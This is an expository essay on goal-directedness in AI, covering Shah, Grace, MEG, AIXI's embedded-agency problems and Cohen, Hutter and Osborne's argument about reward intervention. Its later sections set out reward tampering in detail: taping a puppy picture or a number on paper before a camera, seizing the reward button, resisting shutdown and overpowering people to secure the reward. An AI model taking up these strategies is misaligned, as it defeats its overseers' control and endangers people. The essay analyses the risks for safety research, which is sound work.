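An observer who may invent any goal at all can describe anything as pursuing one. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives the construction. Take any policy, and define a utility function *U* over histories *h* and actions *a*:

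$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Because the policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, it maximises *U*. This is true of a robot that only twitches and of a system that always picks the action whose name begins with "A".

Shah argues that intelligence alone doesn't show that a system has goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. People might still choose to build AI that has goals. Shah was answering an argument that very intelligent AI would be dangerous. That argument starts from the fact that a system whose choices don't fit any consistent ranking can lose out by its own standards, for example by paying for a series of swaps that leaves it with what it had at the start. It concludes that a very intelligent system would avoid such losses by maximising expected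 utility, and that this would make it dangerous.

He makes an exception for systems that contain an explicit utility function, which must be fairly simple for anyone to write it down. AIXI is the clearest case, because its formula adds up rewards, and nobody has to infer this from its actions. The charge of triviality is therefore a problem for accounts of wanting that rely on behaviour alone, but not for the claim that AIXI maximises reward.

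Those accounts can answer by comparing the lengths of descriptions. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 random twitches, each left or right. A plain list of them takes about 1,000 bits. Shah's utility function has to contain the same list, so describing the robot as an agent saves nothing. Now suppose a system takes the shortest route to the blue balloon from any of 100 squares. Listing one of four moves for each square takes 200 bits, while naming one balloon out of four takes 2. The description that uses the goal also needs a short planning program, but it may still be shorter overall. Another participant in *Why are we sure that AI will want something* noted that a goal defined over an AI's own actions would have to contain almost all of the AI's intelligence to produce anything useful.

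This answer works as long as the descriptions differ a lot in length. When their lengths are close, the result depends on the language the observer writes them in, a problem AIXI's prior also has.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gave Shah a different reply in 2021. She argued that even if the pressure to be consistent doesn't rule out any behaviour, it can make some behaviour more likely. It also matters, she said, whether a system's actions fit the preferences it actually has, regardless of whether an outsider could invent preferences that fit. Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so they don't move either. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

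Grace thinks that a system with conflicting preferences, and some means of noticing and correcting them, will tend to become more goal-directed. The strength of this tendency is unknown, and Grace points out that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. Shah responded that he had meant something different from the claim Grace was answering. The exchange matters mainly for systems whose preferences are still forming. AIXI's preferences are consistent from the start, so they would not change in this way. But the parked cars raise a problem for anyone who identifies wanting with behaviour, since the difference between the couples exists before either car moves.

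### Whether the system would adapt

The adaptation test from the previous section can reveal such differences. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for reducing the flow of water, but it won't adjust if someone widens the pipe. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example against the approach of Orseau and colleagues, which is based only on what a system actually does and so may lead us to mistake a lucky fit for a purpose. They add that the description of a single choice between two options is already too short for any goal to shorten it. They define agents as, roughly, systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently.

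Their main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and tries to go left or right, but it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$$

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30, so it tries to go right. The experimenter then changes the rule so that the cheese is usually on the left. The chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change tries to go left. This shows that the location of the cheese helps explain the mouse's policy.

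A further experiment can separate the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has reason to adapt to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them, under fairly strong assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to the changes.

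By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally does not. Butlin would still call the finished policy an agent, because past learning explains what it does.

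AIXI never stops learning, but it may still fail to adapt. In the button example, the 20-step AIXI tries the button and adapts when its effect changes, but the five-step AIXI never presses it, so the change has no effect on its behavior. Kenton and colleagues require that the system be aware of the change, so a fair experiment would have to give the five-step AIXI some evidence about the button, such as a record of one rewarded press. It would then adapt too, so it counts as an agent, but an experimenter would discover this only by supplying the missing evidence.

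### How much a goal predicts

Both definitions so far divide systems into agents and non-agents, although Orseau and colleagues attach a probability to the classification. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how strongly a system pursues a given goal. Following Dennett, they base their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on how well the goal predicts the system's behaviour.

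The calculation starts with a utility function *U*. For each average score that a system could achieve on *U*, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its level of skill. They then pick the policy from this set that best predicts the real system, and measure how much better it does than guessing:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_{D}\left[\log\hat\pi(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right]$$

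Here π is the system's actual policy, π̂ is one of the predicting policies, *D* is a decision with |*D*| options, and Pa_*D* is the information the system has when it decides.

Consider a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is that it will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to its actual choice is

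$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx-0.50$$

A coin toss would score ln ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random has a MEG of 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely the system's performance is to be an accident, whether good or bad. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative score.

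AIXI can therefore count as consistently avoiding reward under the signed measure when it is doing its best to get some. Suppose the button gives a reward of 1 and the five-step AIXI keeps working for 0.6. It chooses the worse option every time, so with reward as *U* it scores the maximum of 0.69 per step, or −0.69 with the sign. This happens because MEG compares AIXI's choices with the environment as it really is, and this AIXI is mistaken about the environment. The definition by Orseau and colleagues can allow for such mistakes, since it lets an agent be uncertain about its surroundings and learn.

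MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for any goal that a system's decisions can't affect. Solomonoff induction's forecasts don't affect which bit arrives next, so its MEG is zero for every goal about the sequence itself. Its forecasts do affect its score for accuracy, so its MEG for that goal could be positive.

In small experiments on a grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues found that MEG fell towards zero as they made a good policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area but kept the policy optimal, because more policies could succeed by chance. The score stayed high when they let the algorithm search for the best-fitting goal, because the policy headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal explained this better than the one they had originally specified.

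A version of Shah's construction applies here too. If *U* may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up, and they warn that measuring a language model's pursuit of goals concerning its own text would reveal little. Conversely, a system may look aimless if nobody measures the variable it is pursuing. The score can also change when the system meets new situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a system's internal workings might eventually solve some of these problems.

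Later work has followed that suggestion. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) keeps the intentional stance but includes a policy's internal mechanisms in its measure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of how a language-model agent behaves when its environment changes or it faces several goals with probing, which reads information from a model's internal activity.

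Other researchers doubt that there is a single correct answer. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether agents can in principle be distinguished from everything else. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) take the positions stated in their titles. For example, if AIXI's operators press the reward button whenever they are pleased, and AIXI has no way to tamper with the reward, "it wants reward" and "it wants to please its operators" predict the same actions. To tell which is right, an observer would need to see a situation where the two predict different actions, or read AIXI's formula.

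### Steering past obstacles

In 2023 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, used a looser, "behaviorist" sense of wanting, in which a system keeps steering towards some target no matter what obstacles arise. AI systems at the time were poor at long projects, such as novel large-scale engineering, and showed little behaviour that resembled wanting. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact. He predicted that a system that reliably completes long projects would have to want things in this sense, because such projects run into many unforeseen obstacles. He did not claim that the system's target would be the one its developers had trained it to pursue.

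Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in the same sense in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a chess program as wanting to win without claiming that it feels anything. They argue that training AI to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to persist towards some target, and that its developers can't reliably choose that target. Fortnow's complaint about metaphor is weaker against this sense of wanting, because observers can check whether a system finds another route when someone blocks the first.

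Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, raised the more serious objection that a system might be very good at answering the question "which action would maximise *X*?" without wanting *X*. It would answer just as well if asked about *Y* instead. People can likewise work out how to do a terrible thing without wanting to do it.

Supporters of Soares replied with an argument he had made elsewhere, that the world is too unpredictable for a system to write out a complete plan in advance. Even in chess, no feasible list of instructions could cover every reply the opponent might make. A system asked for a full plan to do something difficult might therefore report failure, or recommend running another reasoning system that can respond to events. Otherwise it would have to give one instruction at a time, asking for new observations as it went. In the last two cases, something has to keep steering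 towards the goal.

One critic responded that a user could repeat the question at each step. The system might then care only about giving a good answer each time, or about nothing at all. The critic imagined training an AI for a six-month project by having a person rate each hour of its work. Such an AI might try to satisfy the rater or pursue some other substitute goal, without ever aiming at the result six months away.

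Christiano responded that if wanting *X* only means proposing good ways to get *X* when asked, then users can change what the system wants by asking for something else. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on wants that people can't change so easily and can't safely test for. In his view, Soares moved from the first kind of want to the second without showing that a system with the first also has the second.

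Another participant suggested that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A language model that answers questions may want nothing, but a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step towards *X* and carries out each step wants *X* in the behaviourist sense, even though no single component does.

AIXI is like that larger program. Part of its formula calculates the expected reward of each action. Christiano's objection applies to this part, since it would work equally well for some other quantity, as the exchange of goals in the previous section showed. But AIXI always calculates its own expected future reward and performs the action that maximizes it. No user can substitute a different quantity, so AIXI as a whole has the kind of want that Christiano was looking for.

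One could separate the two parts by building an adviser that calculates AIXI's best action and prints it for a person to carry out or ignore. If the person always obeyed, they would take the same actions as AIXI, including any attempt to seize the reward channel. But the person could ask the adviser to maximise a different quantity the next day. The calculation would not favour actions that prevent this, because AIXI's formula assumes that every later action will maximise the same sum.

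AIXI would not become such an adviser if it were connected to a screen instead of a motor, because its messages would then be its actions. It would choose the message it expected to bring the most reward, whether or not the message was true.

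## Whether AIXI can model the machine that runs it

The argument that AIXI would take over its reward channel assumes that AIXI can learn how the channel works and plan to interfere with it. AIXI's definition seems to make this hard, because it places AIXI outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating them. The environment programs in AIXI's formula read its actions and print its percepts, but the calculation that picks the actions happens outside those programs.

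AIXI is defined as separate from its environment, but any real machine that approximated it would be an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it acts on. This mismatch might stop the machine from tampering with its reward, or it might only make it careless about its own computer. The answer depends on what an environment program can describe.

### Wires inside the environment

In a 2012 forum discussion, one commenter argued that if AIXI's inputs came through wires, and AIXI could order a robot to reconnect those wires to a source of high reward, it would do so. Another objected that this was no proof, and that in terms of Turing machines, AIXI has no option to "change the input wires" or the machine itself.

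The objector was right about the tape on which Hutter's environment writes percepts, since no action can alter a symbol between the writing and the reading. But the tape is an abstraction. A copper wire that carries rewards to a real machine is one of the things an environment program has to describe. Let *w* be 0 while the wire is intact and 1 once the robot has reconnected it, and let *g*(*s*) be the score that the judges give to the state of the world *s*. A program could then compute the reward in each cycle *t* like this:

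$$r_t=\begin{cases}g(s_t) & \text{if } w_t=0\\ 1 & \text{if } w_t=1\end{cases}\qquad\quad w_t=1\ \text{ if } w_{t-1}=1 \text{ or } a_t=\text{reconnect}$$

This program reads actions and prints percepts, so AIXI's sum includes it. Reconnecting the wire is an ordinary action, and the program prints 1s after it. Ring and Orseau's delusion box works the same way, because the box and the inner environment together form one program.

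The commenter who had described the robot also gave a more everyday example. Suppose AIXI sees through a camera and gets a high reward whenever a happy puppy is in view. In a bare laboratory, AIXI follows the puppy around, but if it had a printer and some tape, it could print a picture of a happy puppy and tape it to the lens.

A program that models the wire doesn't have to be much longer than the alternatives. The rule above needs extra bits to specify what reconnecting does, but a program that simulates the physics of the room needs no such rule, because the laws that make the wire carry a signal also determine what happens when someone reconnects it. An AIXI that has seen a lot of its surroundings is therefore more likely to put weight on such a program, although nobody has proved that it would outweigh all the alternatives.

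The other half of the objection, about changing the machine itself, is sound. A program could simulate the whole room, including the computer that runs AIXI. In each cycle, it would read AIXI's action and set the voltage on the simulated computer's output wire to match. If a simulated laser cut that computer in half, the program would still receive the next action from outside the simulation and set the voltage accordingly. A program could include a special rule that actions have no effect after the laser strikes. Even then, AIXI's formula would treat AIXI as still choosing actions, though without effect, because each later maximum in the formula assumes that AIXI will pick the best action.

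AIXI is also uncomputable, while the programs in its sum are computable, so none of them can reproduce its choices in general. AIXItl is computable, but it needs far more computing time than it allows the programs it considers.

| Event | Can an environment program describe it? |
|---|---|
| Someone reconnects the reward wire | Yes, as a change in later rewards |
| Someone swaps the cables to a robot's two arms | Yes, as a change in what each action does |
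| Percepts stop for good | Yes, as a program that stops printing |
| Someone alters the calculation that picks AIXI's actions | Only through the effects on its percepts |

### The anvil problem

AIXI's position outside the world led Yudkowsky to a well-known prediction, quoted in the wiki entry *Anvil Problem*, that both AIXI and AIXItl would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He reasoned that they can't conceive of an outside event changing their own computation.

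AIXI is less curious than this suggests, because it experiments only when it expects the information to bring more reward than it would get by not experimenting. Martin and colleagues showed that it can represent death as the end of percepts, but it has difficulty working out which events would kill it. An engineer who knows where the computer is can infer that an anvil landing on it would end AIXI's choices. AIXI can't make this inference, so without other evidence, the weight it gives to a program in which the anvil kills it depends only on the program's length.

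That can be fatal even if AIXI never experiments. Suppose a robot is carrying AIXI's computer to a place where AIXI will earn a reward of 0.6 per step, and 1,000 steps remain. A safe route takes ten steps. Another takes eight but passes under an industrial press, which will crush the computer. The shorter route gains 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and risks losing about 595, so AIXI prefers it if it puts the chance of that loss below about 0.2%. If the program that predicts the loss is nine bits longer than one in which nothing happens, AIXI's estimate falls just below that threshold, so it takes the shorter route and the computer is crushed.

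In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia suggests attaching a scanner that reports the states of the computer's transistors, since Hutter's equations put no limit on what a percept may contain. Bensinger accepts that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's reports. But it would still calculate every future action from its full history, so it couldn't anticipate that damage to its memory chips would make it forget. After noticing dirt on its camera lens, it might even wrongly expect to see better once an anvil had removed the lens.

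Xia also proposes lowering AIXI's reward as it approaches a cliff. Bensinger answers that some dangers give no warning, and that an AIXI that avoided all cliffs couldn't rescue climbers. Small penalties also don't teach AIXI to avoid a permanent loss. If some program predicted a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, AIXI might still jump. To prevent this, the expected penalty would have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn.

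A reader of the dialogue asked why two identical AIXI machines couldn't come to recognise each other. Another replied that this wouldn't teach them about death, because the survivor would still receive percepts, and the other machine's destruction would be just one more observation. The first reader then imagined several AIXItl machines in a room, each able to read the others' percepts. If an anvil fell on one of them, the others would read garbage from it and might conclude that anvils are bad for machines of their kind. But AIXItl's formula contains no assumption that the machines are alike.

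Hutter has defended AIXI in conversations with Wyeth by pointing out that people believed in immaterial souls for centuries and mostly managed fine. But people also have pain and reflexes, and a parent who read Bensinger's dialogue remarked that small children would make the same mistake as AIXI if nobody watched them. This fits Hutter's earlier view that a robot with an AIXI brain would need a teacher and some built-in ability to survive.

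Bensinger writes that, despite this blindness, AIXI would learn from enough data that its best policy is to "seize control of the reward button" and neutralise anyone who might stop it.

### Two games that AIXItl loses

Soares described games in which a machine running AIXItl fails because others can inspect or measure it. In one, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and a robot called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade if the first eight registers of Rob's memory hold a program that is certain to drop Rob's cargo on the next turn. AIXItl runs in Rob's memory but controls only the register that holds Rob's next move. It can drop the cargo but can't write the required program, so it never gets the $100, however often it plays.

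In another game, nobody needs to read AIXItl's code. A box gives one prize to anyone who asks for it, and all ten to anyone who carries out a very large computation. If a thermometer on the box detects too much heat, the box destroys the prizes. AIXItl works through an enormous number of programs in every cycle, even when it asks for only one prize, so it gives off too much heat and gets nothing.

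In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) considers this a poor example. A machine that controlled which computations it ran would learn that heavy ones lose it prizes, and a machine without that control faces an unfair test. Wyeth prefers the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, planning to behave properly this time, because "it does not predict its own decisions, it plans them".

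In the discussion of Soares's games, one participant agreed that AIXI would use electromagnetic radiation to flip bits on its own input channel if that raised its reward, but thought that AIXItl wouldn't give up anything to keep a cosmic ray from changing its code. AIXItl might notice that its memory matches its calculations, but it would still assume that it will go on acting as AIXItl.

Suppose AIXI has secured a reward of 1 per step for its remaining 1,000 steps. Radiation has a 5% chance of ruining the cable that carries the rewards, on average halfway through. The expected loss is 0.05 × 500 = 25, so it is worth giving up ten steps of reward to fit a lead plate over the cable. If the processor runs the same risk, a plate over the processor would prevent the same expected loss. But AIXI will fit that plate only if its programs assign such a loss a probability above 10/500 = 2%, and it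 can't work out that probability by considering what the processor does.

### Whether AIXI would conclude that its actions do nothing

Christiano (2011), in *AIXI and Existential Despair*, raised a more serious problem, which would interfere with AIXI's tampering as well as its self-protection. He imagined a machine running an approximation of AIXI inside an indestructible box, with one wire to bring percepts in and another to send actions out. Simple physical laws govern everything, including the machine, and the machine can discover them.

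Two programs could then predict its percepts perfectly. In the control program, the machine's actions set the voltage on the output wire, and physics determines everything else. In the spectator program, physics determines the voltage too, because the machine is a physical object. The spectator program ignores the actions it reads. Christiano supposes that the control program is about 10,000 bits longer, because it has to specify where and when the actions take effect. Its weight is then smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

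The spectator program predicts the same rewards whatever the machine does. If *w*_q is the weight of program *q* and *V*_q(*a*) is the total reward it predicts after action *a*, then the machine prefers *a* to *b* when

$$\sum_q w_q\,[V_q(a)-V_q(b)]>0$$

The spectator program adds zero to this sum. If the control program were the only other one, the machine would behave normally. But another program might ignore the actions unless they spell out a certain 19-bit string, and then give a large reward. If this exception makes it 100 bits longer than the spectator program, it still outweighs the control program by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁰⁰. The machine would try the string, get nothing, and move on to the next program of this kind.

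A reader suggested that each such program has a counterpart that subtracts the same reward, so the two cancel. They would cancel exactly only if their weights were equal, and Christiano thought it outlandishly unlikely that all the strange programs would cancel.

In a later comment on *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Wyeth replied that AIXI's penalty for complexity doesn't apply to actions as it does to percepts. Hutter's programs receive the actions as input, so they don't have to generate them. But the control program still has to specify which wire the actions drive, which is what Christiano's 10,000 bits were for. Wyeth also expects programs that ignore the actions to cancel out of AIXI's comparisons. This is true of the spectator program but not of the program with the 19-bit string.

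A stronger reply is that the exact AIXI generally has no spectator program to consider, because such a program would have to compute AIXI's choices from physics, and no program can do that in general. A program that instead reads the choices from its input is a control program.

This reply doesn't apply to a computable approximation. Christiano noted that such a machine couldn't run a complete simulation of its surroundings, which include the machine itself, so it could check only a few of the spectator program's predictions. It might therefore keep favoring the control program, whose predictions are easier to check. But he thought it would probably stop doing so if it could observe its own hardware running.

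### Learning from interference

When something interferes with AIXI's choices, the ordinary version learns nothing about its computer. Suppose engineers attach an electrode to the computer, and while the electrode is on, a robot arm moves left although the formula picks "right". The formula treats past actions as inputs, so if the record says "left", every program receives "left" as input, and the arm's movement doesn't count as evidence against any of them. AIXI carries on as if the interference had been brief and came from outside its computer.

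Wyeth and Hutter invented a variant that Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, after the hardening of electronics against radiation. It ignores the record of past actions. Instead, it uses its percepts *e* to recalculate what AIXI would have chosen in each earlier cycle:

$$a^*_t=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

Here π_AIXI is AIXI's policy, and *a*\* is the action AIXI would have taken without interference. The two versions then have different histories to explain.

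| Electrode | Formula picks | Arm moves | Ordinary AIXI's history | Hardened AIXI's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| On | Right | Left | Left | Right |

In hardened AIXI's history, "right" leads to a movement to the left whenever the electrode is on. Only programs that include the electrode's effect on the chip predict this, so after several harmless interventions, programs that describe the chip's physics will have gained weight. These programs should also predict that an anvil would interfere with the chip permanently, perhaps ending all reward. Hardened AIXI would then avoid the anvil, although it would still not believe that the chip produces its choices.

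Wyeth proved part of this. If a computable process corrupts its actions, hardened AIXI earns as much reward as ordinary AIXI would in an environment with the corruption built in. The argument from the electrode to the anvil is informal, and it depends on engineers teaching the machine the lessons before it has dangerous powers.

It also assumes that the machine calculates AIXI's choices exactly. An approximation given more computing time might recalculate its old choices, find better ones, and mistake its own past errors for interference. Wyeth thinks it might then seek more computing power to prevent further interference, but hasn't been able to prove this.

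### Putting the agent into its own predictions

A more direct way to embed AIXI is to let its programs print the actions as well as the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history of actions and percepts, so its own actions are evidence about the world. When joint AIXI acts, the programs that would have printed that action gain weight.

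No program in the mix can compute AIXI's choices, and joint AIXI has the same problem. Solomonoff's guarantee of fast learning covers only sequences that some program generates, and the actions may not form such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

On this assumption, joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. For some sequences of actions, its probability for the correct reward keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed margin, however long it runs. Ordinary AIXI can't fail in this way, because the copying rule is one of its programs and fits the percepts whatever the actions are.

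Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that, with these probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment in its class, even when an adversary picks the actions. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem.

Rescaling creates a problem for an agent that ought to avoid falling anvils, because it removes the shortfall that Martin and colleagues interpret as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. Joint AIXI could still expect a world in which the reward is zero forever, but it could no longer expect its percepts to end.

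When joint AIXI chooses its own actions, it might never choose the sequences that defeat it. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. Their results show that the usual complaint, that an embedded AIXI obviously can't learn, was partly right but needed a proof.

Other researchers have removed the mismatch between AIXI and its hypotheses by using a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. It can answer at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. If both AIXI and the programs in the mix can consult the oracle, AIXI is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, and some of these worlds contain AIXI. A computer could approximate one such oracle ever more closely, but the resulting agent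 would still be a model with unlimited computing time.

Wyeth uses a reflective oracle to define self-reflective AIXI, which picks its next action by predicting everything that follows, including its own later actions. It can therefore learn that it misbehaves in rooms with radiation, without any of the mechanisms of hardened AIXI. But an agent that predicts its own actions may come to distrust itself.

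In Wyeth's example, an agent wants to swim to another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. Ordinary AIXI jumps in because its formula assumes that it will then choose the best action. Self-reflective AIXI jumps in only if it gives itself more than a 50% chance of swimming, and it can't learn whether it would swim if it never jumps. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself would act almost optimally, but has since marked it as broken and doubts that it is true as stated.

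*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the approach to groups of agents. Each agent weighs possible universes that include its own behaviour, and the construction ensures that the true universe is among them. A universe with several similar agents has a shorter description than one with several different agents, so each agent starts out expecting the others to resemble it. Such an agent has reason to cooperate with an exact copy of itself, even where it could gain by betraying the copy, because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will choose.

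If an anvil falls on a machine that runs the same program, the agent should also be able to use that as evidence about what an anvil would do to its own later actions. The reader who proposed putting several AIXItl machines in a room wanted them to make this inference.

### The button and the computer

Hardened, joint and self-reflective AIXI all still maximise the rewards in their percepts, so a reconnected wire that delivers 1s attracts them as much as it does the original. An agent that can model its own computer also has a reason to protect that computer, as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent had a reason to protect its code once the world could rewrite it.

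The original AIXI could take over its reward button and then lose everything by letting its computer overheat. Once it has a good model of the reward cable, it has reason to resist anyone who tries to disconnect it, but its reaction to someone reaching for the power switch depends on what experience has led it to expect after a shutdown. It could expect zero reward, a jump forward in time or nothing unusual.

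Bengio and colleagues argued that an agent that tampers with its reward would also prevent a shutdown and secure electricity and spare parts. For the original AIXI, this argument also assumes that it has somehow learned that its rewards depend on keeping the computer running. The argument that AIXI would take over the reward button doesn't need this assumption, because the button and its wires are part of the environment that AIXI's programs already describe.

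## Whether AIXI aims at the signal or at what the signal reports

AIXI can represent the cable that carries its reward. Its formula adds up the numbers it receives, so whether it tries to control the cable depends on what it expects to determine those numbers. If it expects them to depend on how well it does its task, the best plan is to do the task, but if it expects them to depend on what comes down the cable, the best plan is to control the cable. As long as the apparatus works normally, both expectations fit everything AIXI has seen.

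*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would notice this ambiguity, resolve it by experiment and then take control of the apparatus. Bengio and colleagues relied on this paper when they called tampering optimal.

### The box and the camera

The argument starts with an impossible device, a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1 and is never wrong. A camera points at the box, software reads the number in the camera's image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers hope the agent will learn which actions raise the number and so make the world better. Because the box is perfect, a badly chosen measure of success can't be the cause of any failure that follows.

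The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. One hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and another is that it equals the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always been the same, so ordinary experience can't favour either hypothesis, and their relative weights remain the same as in the agent's prior.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary for general readers, describes a test in which the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera, then sees which number it receives as its reward.

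As with the untried button, the prior and the horizon decide whether the test is worth making. Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to the camera hypothesis, *r̄* the reward per step it expects without tampering, *m* the number of steps it has left, and *c* the reward it loses by testing. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can leave a paper with a 1 on it in place and gain 1 − *r̄* at every later step. It should test if

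$$p\,(1-\bar r)\,m>c$$

If the camera hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe than the box hypothesis, *p* is 1/1025. With *r̄* = 0.6 and 10,000 steps left, the left side is about 3.9, so the agent would give up almost four steps of full reward to find out which hypothesis is true. The test could require a much smaller sacrifice. If the agent writes a 1 on the paper and the box hypothesis is true, it still gets whatever the box shows and loses only the time spent on the paper.

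Cohen describes the opposite case in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. If one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and the agent counts only the next five rewards, testing which one is true is pointless because the expected gain is at most five billionths of a reward.

In the example, the camera determines the reward, so the agent receives the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. The agent could then test the software that reads the image, or the wire that carries the result. Each time it breaks a link, its reward follows the part nearer to the agent. No experiment can count against the hypothesis that only the arriving reward matters, because the agent reads every result from that reward. This is why Cohen and colleagues say that the agent can never "disambiguate the message from the referent".

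The interviewers asked Cohen why the agent wouldn't just overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward, since changing a line of code seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that the agent would have to do both, because people who noticed the change would shut it down. Once its reward was secure, the agent would also have reason to avoid new and risky operations on its own computer.

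The agent would then turn to protecting the camera. Its sum contains only rewards, so using energy does not in itself reduce the total. If further defences reduced its risk of losing everything over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, the expected gain would be 0.0000009 × 1,000,000 = 0.9 years of full reward. Building them would therefore be worth giving up almost eleven months of maximum reward. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people who might remove the paper all threaten the camera. People also need energy, for instance to grow food, so Cohen and Hutter expect a conflict that people would lose.

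### Six assumptions

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen goes through the paper's six assumptions in order:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis over the camera hypothesis.
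4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it relatively little.
5. If it has a rich enough range of actions, some way of taking over the world probably exists.
6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent in a contest, if winning is possible.

AIXI meets the assumption about hypotheses by definition, at least for computable worlds, because its sum includes every program. It also meets the assumption about planning, because its formula scores information by the reward it leads to. Cohen doesn't think every advanced agent must plan this way, and has designed one that doesn't. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan this way unless someone deliberately builds a different kind.

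The assumption about bias is more doubtful. Cohen thinks it fails for an agent that only plays chess. "Winning brings reward" is a very short hypothesis. The alternative has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a physical process that delivers reward when the computer records a win. If that takes 1,000 more bits, testing it would not be worthwhile over any realistic horizon. An agent that works with computers and cameras already needs detailed models of them, so the camera hypothesis takes few extra bits for that agent.

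Some people would say that Cohen's chess agent believes its reward comes from winning, while others would say that it just wants to win. Cohen thinks they are describing the same thing. He prefers to talk about belief because this draws attention to the large bias that keeps the agent from considering any other source of reward.

Designers might try to create such a bias. For example, they could cover the camera with a false number during training and press a button that marks the resulting reward as wrong. But the button's signal also has to reach the agent through some device. The camera hypothesis becomes "reward is what the camera sees while nobody presses the button", which still fits the data equally well. It is now slightly longer, though, and Cohen thinks designers might be able to add complications until the agent ignores it. Three complications of ten bits each would reduce its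 weight by a factor of about a billion. Nobody has shown that this would work, and Cohen would like others to study it.

A short horizon makes the loss from testing larger relative to the gain, but Cohen warns that the horizon is only as reliable as the clock that enforces it. An agent that counts reward until a timer goes off could gain by breaking the timer. An agent with a long horizon can also lose a lot by testing if its operators are watching, or if its prior gives enough weight to programs in which interference leads to ruin.

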